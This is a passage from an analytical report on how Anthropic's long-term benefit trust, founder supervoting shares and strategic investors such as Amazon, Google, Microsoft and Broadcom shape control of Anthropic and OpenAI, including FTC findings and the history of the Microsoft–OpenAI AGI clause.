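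Those who do own enough stock may want opposite things. If the board delayed a new model by three months for more testing and the company lost $5 billion in sales, a hedge fund could argue that the directors gave too little weight to shareholders' money. If the board instead released the model on time and it caused serious harm, a pension fund could argue that the directors gave too little weight to the public. The directors would probably win either case, because reasonable people disagree about how much testing is enough.

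The duty to balance also gives the mission less protection than it has at OpenAI, whose directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Anthropic's directors may put safety first, but the general duty doesn't require them to. The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because a charity was giving up control of valuable assets. They have never had the same leverage over Anthropic, which has been a for-profit company from the beginning.

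Shareholders don't need $2 million of stock to sue over disloyalty, such as a deal that enriches a founder at the company's expense.

### What the trust has done

Little is publicly known about what the trust has done beyond electing directors and choosing new trustees. It wrote the closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which assesses the company's progress toward its mission in five areas, including technical AI safety and sharing AI's benefits. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, which is more than Delaware requires. The report is useful for holding the company to its promises, but Anthropic chose its own measures of progress.

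Under the charter before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of most of the company's shares. loops presumes that this was to give the trustees time to stop the action through their directors. Anthropic's safety policy has also provided for the board to consult the trust before changing the policy. The trustees haven't said publicly what advice they gave or whether the board followed it.

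Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions, but the trust can do so only indirectly. According to Popular AI, the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the directors not to release it and replace those who refused, but the model might be released before they had done so.

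The trust isn't publicly known to have removed a director or prevented a release. The OpenAI Foundation's record is a little stronger, because its safety committee has twice asked for a delay, according to its chairman's testimony. Anthropic's trustees may have had a similar effect in private, and directors who know the trust can replace them might act carefully without being told to. Both possibilities would be easier to believe if the trust described its work in more detail.

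Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust chose both as directors, so its choices affect who oversees safety. Neither is an AI safety specialist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and the trustees' backgrounds and choice of directors support his view.

### Protection from investors or control by founders?

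Anthropic says that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." On this account, Class F protects the mission from investors who would give up safety for profit. That danger is plausible because many of Anthropic's new shareholders know little about AI safety and bought the stock to make money. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, also expected the listing to put the company's unusual structure under growing pressure.

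But even without Class F, the trust would have limited public shareholders' power. They could have elected three of the seven directors, but they couldn't have forced a merger or a charter change, because the trust's directors could have refused to propose one. So Anthropic needed another reason to give the founders a majority of the votes.

Class F may be meant to protect the trust from the old override. If a large majority of shareholders could still have changed the trust, investors might eventually have bought enough stock to do it, and a permanent founders' majority would have stopped them. The founders also had a more ordinary motive, since they might have lost their own board seats without Class F. Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026), and all seven founders together would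 have been a minority in any vote.

Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years. The Council of Institutional Investors, which objected to SpaceX's terms, wants votes to match holdings and any exception to end within seven years of listing. Anthropic's structure meets neither condition, since Class F carries no economic stake and could last for decades. An investor could reasonably argue that Anthropic is safer than SpaceX in one respect, because its founders can't choose most of the directors. No single founder controls the Class F vote either, while Musk alone controls the vote at SpaceX.

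That reply depends on the trust being a real check, which on paper it is. The trust's directors can fire the chief executive, and the founders can't use their 50.1% of the vote to stop them. Turning Anthropic into an ordinary company with no public purpose, selling it, or rewriting its charter would take both the directors' approval and the founders' votes.

Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. The override is the best argument for his view, because a trust that the founders and staff can overrule has little power against founders whom the staff admire. He also notes that Anthropic says it won't slow down on its own, beyond letting outside evaluators into the company. A trust that wanted Anthropic to go further would be opposing the founders' central strategy.

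Still, the founders would have to ask their employees to vote against a group of respected outsiders, probably in public and during an argument about safety, so they might prefer to compromise. The trustees could make a compromise more likely by filling their board seats promptly and telling employees and the public what they are worried about. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 partly because they gave the staff almost no reason to support them.

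In the Lawfare podcast episode *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed the structure as an experiment in corporate governance. The experiment has no result yet, since the trust and the founders have never openly disagreed. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who could say no if profit and the mission conflicted. The trust's directors could object first, but if the founders insisted, the outcome would probably depend on the employees.

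## Microsoft, Amazon and Google as investors in OpenAI and Anthropic

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no say in electing its directors. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by late 2024 without getting a vote or a seat on its board. All three are strategic investors, meaning that they own part of an AI developer and also do business or compete with it. They rent computers to the developers, resell their models and build rival ones. Because the developers need their money and computing power, these investors can negotiate contract rights that ordinary shares don't carry.

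### The contract rights the FTC found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered the three investors, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff reported the results a year later in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The terms varied, and the FTC removed many names and details to protect trade secrets. Each of these rights appeared in at least one partnership:

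- The investor's executives could advise the developer, and the investor got advance notice of important decisions.
- The investor received confidential information, such as the developer's finances, its customer numbers and its methods for building models.
- The developer had to use the investor's cloud exclusively, or couldn't release a new model on its own service before the investor's platform had it.
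- The developer had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

FTC staff call the last arrangement "circular spending." In 2023, for example, Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, the same amount as Amazon's first investment. If those services cost Amazon $2.5 billion to provide, it in effect paid $2.5 billion for a $4 billion stake. The saving is smaller if Amazon could have sold that capacity to someone else, which was likely while AI chips were scarce. One investor said publicly that it made its investment and cloud deals separately, but the FTC found internal documents suggesting that several of the companies saw them as linked.

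The redactions make it hard to tell whether any investor could veto a developer's other deals. An exclusivity clause can have much the same effect as a veto, because the developer must ask its partner to waive the clause before signing with one of the partner's rivals. Moving to another cloud is also slow. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, in July 2019 and was apparently still moving 17 months later.

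### Microsoft's bargain with OpenAI

Under the 2019 agreement, Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider and preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. Microsoft also built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. The two companies renewed the exclusive cloud arrangement in January 2023, when Microsoft invested again.

OpenAI had licensed only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's board decided whether that had happened, so it could in principle end the commercial rights of the company's largest investor.

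A 2023 agreement made it much harder for OpenAI to end Microsoft's rights by reaching AGI. It reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion, the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft. Microsoft would therefore keep its rights until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

Microsoft had also prepared for OpenAI's collapse. During the crisis of November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, which helped bring Sam Altman back. Satya Nadella said at the time that Microsoft could carry on the work without OpenAI: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

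OpenAI needed Microsoft's cooperation for its 2025 restructuring because the plan would replace Microsoft's capped claim on profits with ordinary shares. Microsoft also used the negotiations to get a new contract. Microsoft (2025) put its stake at about 27%, worth $135 billion. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, about 18 times what Microsoft had invested. Not all of that revenue will be profit, because Microsoft has to pay for the data centers.

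Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware. But it also weakened the AGI clause. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights would cover models built after such a declaration. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* points out that OpenAI's board lost its sole power to decide whether AGI had been reached.

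Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is the clearest case of a partner changing an AI developer's rules through a contract. OpenAI's board had little reason to limit its own power over AGI, except that it needed Microsoft's support for the restructuring.

The agreement lasted six months before the companies changed it again.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
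| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models for use in other software | Mostly only on Azure until AGI | On any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until experts verify AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft (2026) described the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

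Amazon was probably one reason Microsoft's exclusive deal with OpenAI ended. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which would use Amazon's Trainium chips for some of its work. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Instead, it gave up exclusivity in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Exclusivity got Microsoft better terms for letting OpenAI work with its rivals, but it didn't keep them out. OpenAI had more leverage by then because Amazon was offering it money and chips.

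### SoftBank's deadline

In spring 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28.

SoftBank got the corporation without profit caps that it wanted. But OpenAI's leaders wanted the same thing and had announced their plan months earlier, so SoftBank's deadline explains when OpenAI restructured better than why. The deadline may also have helped Microsoft and the attorneys general, who knew that a long delay could cost OpenAI $20 billion. The two attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control despite SoftBank's condition.

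### Amazon, Google and the private sale

Amazon and Google expanded their deals with Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, according to Augment Pulse. Fortune (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depended on milestones, and that its contract capped Google's stake in Anthropic at 15%.

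After Anthropic's stock market listing in November, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Both stakes consist entirely of non-voting Class N stock.

Seven technology companies, including Google, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing, at the same $83 a share that public investors paid. The figures come from *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

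| Buyer | Paid | Stake bought | Main business with Anthropic or the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | 0.91% | Cloud computing and AI chips |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | 0.91% | AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 0.23% | AI chips |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | 0.09% | Leases computing equipment to Anthropic |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | 0.09% | Cloud computing |
| Micron | $1 billion | 0.09% | Memory chips |
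| TSMC Partners | $500 million | 0.05% | Its parent company manufactures chips |

Google and AMD had already agreed to provide $12.5 billion of this money later, subject to conditions. They paid it early, so Anthropic no longer had to meet milestones to receive it.

The buyers together got only 2.4% of the company, so they could hardly have affected an election even if their shares had carried votes. Their business with Anthropic is far larger than their stake. Anthropic owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion through June 2033, for example, and owes Broadcom about $125 billion in rent over five years.

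### How financing and leases give suppliers leverage

Some suppliers have agreed to fund Anthropic only as it reaches certain goals. AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the company received and installed AMD's chips. Rijo reports that Google can tie its funding to revenue targets.

Suppose a supplier promises to buy $1 billion of stock each time Anthropic installs another fifth of the chips it has ordered. If Anthropic's directors delay a data center by six months, the company also waits six months longer for the money. If the purchases depended on a revenue target instead, holding back a model for more safety tests could delay them too. Such conditions can discourage a delay even if the supplier doesn't vote against it or know the reason for it. They also bind the supplier, which must pay once Anthropic reaches the goal.

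Leases can also make a delay expensive. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay for some computing capacity whether or not it uses it. If it stopped training a model for three months, it might have to keep paying for the idle computers. Anthropic spent about $9 billion, or 55% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

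Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the rent it charges. Anthropic can use the loan only to pay that rent and can't take any of it in cash. The interest rate is normally 9%, but rises to 13% on amounts borrowed during what the contract calls a "Breach Period." If the interest compounds quarterly, each $1 billion borrowed adds about $93 million to the debt in the first year at 9% and $136 million at 13%.

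Broadcom is Anthropic's supplier, lessor, shareholder and potential lender. Anthropic itself warned that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). Broadcom would gain as a shareholder if Anthropic cancelled equipment it didn't need, but would lose far more as the lessor.

The listing weakened the leverage that Anthropic's suppliers had from conditional funding. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. Google and AMD still had $12.5 billion to provide, and Amazon had $15 billion left in July, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic could probably do without this money for a while. But it has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $71 billion is due within a year. Suppliers would regain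 leverage if Anthropic's revenue fell short of expectations and investors became less willing to buy its shares.

Anthropic has some leverage of its own, because a supplier that expects tens of billions of dollars from one customer can't easily do without it. Cloud companies and chipmakers also compete for Anthropic's business. One cloud company told the FTC that its partnership helped keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

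### Why an investor may prefer no votes

Votes at Anthropic would be of little use to Amazon or Google because the founders could outvote them. Lacking votes doesn't reduce the resale value of their Class N shares either, since an unaffiliated buyer would generally get voting stock.

Having no votes can also help an investor avoid merger rules. In the United States, companies must notify the government before certain large purchases of voting stock or assets, but generally not before buying non-voting shares. Regulators can still examine the relationship. Britain's competition authority opened inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024, then closed both.

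After Sam Altman returned in 2023, Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board who could attend meetings but not vote. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, during antitrust scrutiny. It lost little by leaving, because OpenAI kept giving it information and planned regular meetings with its partners.

Accounting gives investors another reason to avoid votes. American rules generally presume that an investor with at least 20% of a company's voting stock has significant influence over it. Accountants also consider board seats and close business ties when judging influence. An investor with significant influence must include its share of the company's profits or losses in its own results. If an AI developer lost $10 billion in a year, an investor with 25% would have to report a loss of $2.5 billion. An investor without significant influence can often report changes in the value of its stake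 instead. AllMind reports that Amazon marked up its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion in one quarter of 2026.

Amazon has chosen to limit its formal stake in Anthropic. It lent the company $6.2 billion through notes that can convert into 1.84 billion shares, worth about $153 billion at the offering price. Converting all of them would give Amazon 23.6% of the company, but a 12% ownership cap limits how many it can convert at a time, and Amazon decided not to waive it. The cap is presumably based on a wider count of shares than the one that puts Amazon's stake at 14.6%. Amazon still keeps most of the possible gain, because the remaining notes convert later as the cap allows.

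Non-voting shares may also leave an investor freer to bargain. Without votes, Amazon and Google don't count as controlling shareholders under Delaware law, so they don't owe Anthropic a controller's duty of loyalty. As suppliers, they can generally ask for the highest price they can get.

### Which rights partners are known to have used

| Right or condition | Who had it | Known result |
|---|---|---|
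| Cooperation with OpenAI's restructuring | Microsoft | More cloud sales, rights after AGI and an outside check on OpenAI's board |
| Exclusive sale of OpenAI's models | Microsoft | An end to its revenue payments in exchange for letting OpenAI use rivals |
| A deadline for funding | SoftBank | Pressure to finish the restructuring in 2025 |
| Access to business information | At least one cloud company | Regular updates, including weekly revenue trends |
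| Funding tied to milestones | Amazon, Google and AMD | No known change to an Anthropic decision |
| Higher interest after a breach | Broadcom | No known use |

There is much less evidence of investors influencing Anthropic than OpenAI. Amazon and Google have much larger stakes in Anthropic than any of its founders, but neither is publicly known to have changed its choice of directors, its safety policy or a decision about releasing a model. Zinner likewise points out that the existence of suppliers' contract rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

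Partners may have had influence that left no public evidence. An executive at a developer might drop an idea because it would break a contract, and nobody outside would hear about it. The FTC found that the use of consultation rights varied, but redactions hide most of the details. Its evidence on the flow of information is stronger. One investor thought its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI developers would need, which would help it plan data centers and chips.

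### Whose interests this leverage serves

A pension fund with $1 billion of Anthropic stock can't get terms like Broadcom's, even though Broadcom paid the same amount for its new stake, because the fund has no chips to withhold or equipment to lease. Before the listing, a financial investor with enough money could bargain as SoftBank did at OpenAI, but someone who buys shares on the stock exchange accepts the existing terms.

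Strategic investors also have business interests that can hurt the other shareholders. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic but all of its own cloud business. If it charged Anthropic an extra $1 billion for cloud services, it would lose about $146 million through its shares but gain $854 million overall, at the expense of Anthropic's other shareholders. Competition from Google and Microsoft limits how much Amazon can charge, and all of Anthropic's shareholders benefit if its partners supply chips that it couldn't get elsewhere.

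Little evidence suggests that these investors have used their leverage to make AI safer. They sell computing power, so they usually gain when a developer trains bigger models and serves more customers, and the known conditions on their investments reward installed chips and revenue. But they could be more cautious if a disaster threatened their own businesses, and an investor that builds rival models might even welcome a delay.

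Other shareholders can't fully judge these deals because the companies disclose them unevenly. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen business ties, only four of which were named in both sides' documents. Amazon and Anthropic also reported values for the same convertible notes that differed by $15.7 billion. Anthropic has published many of the contracts but redacted the revenue targets it must meet to receive Google's funding.
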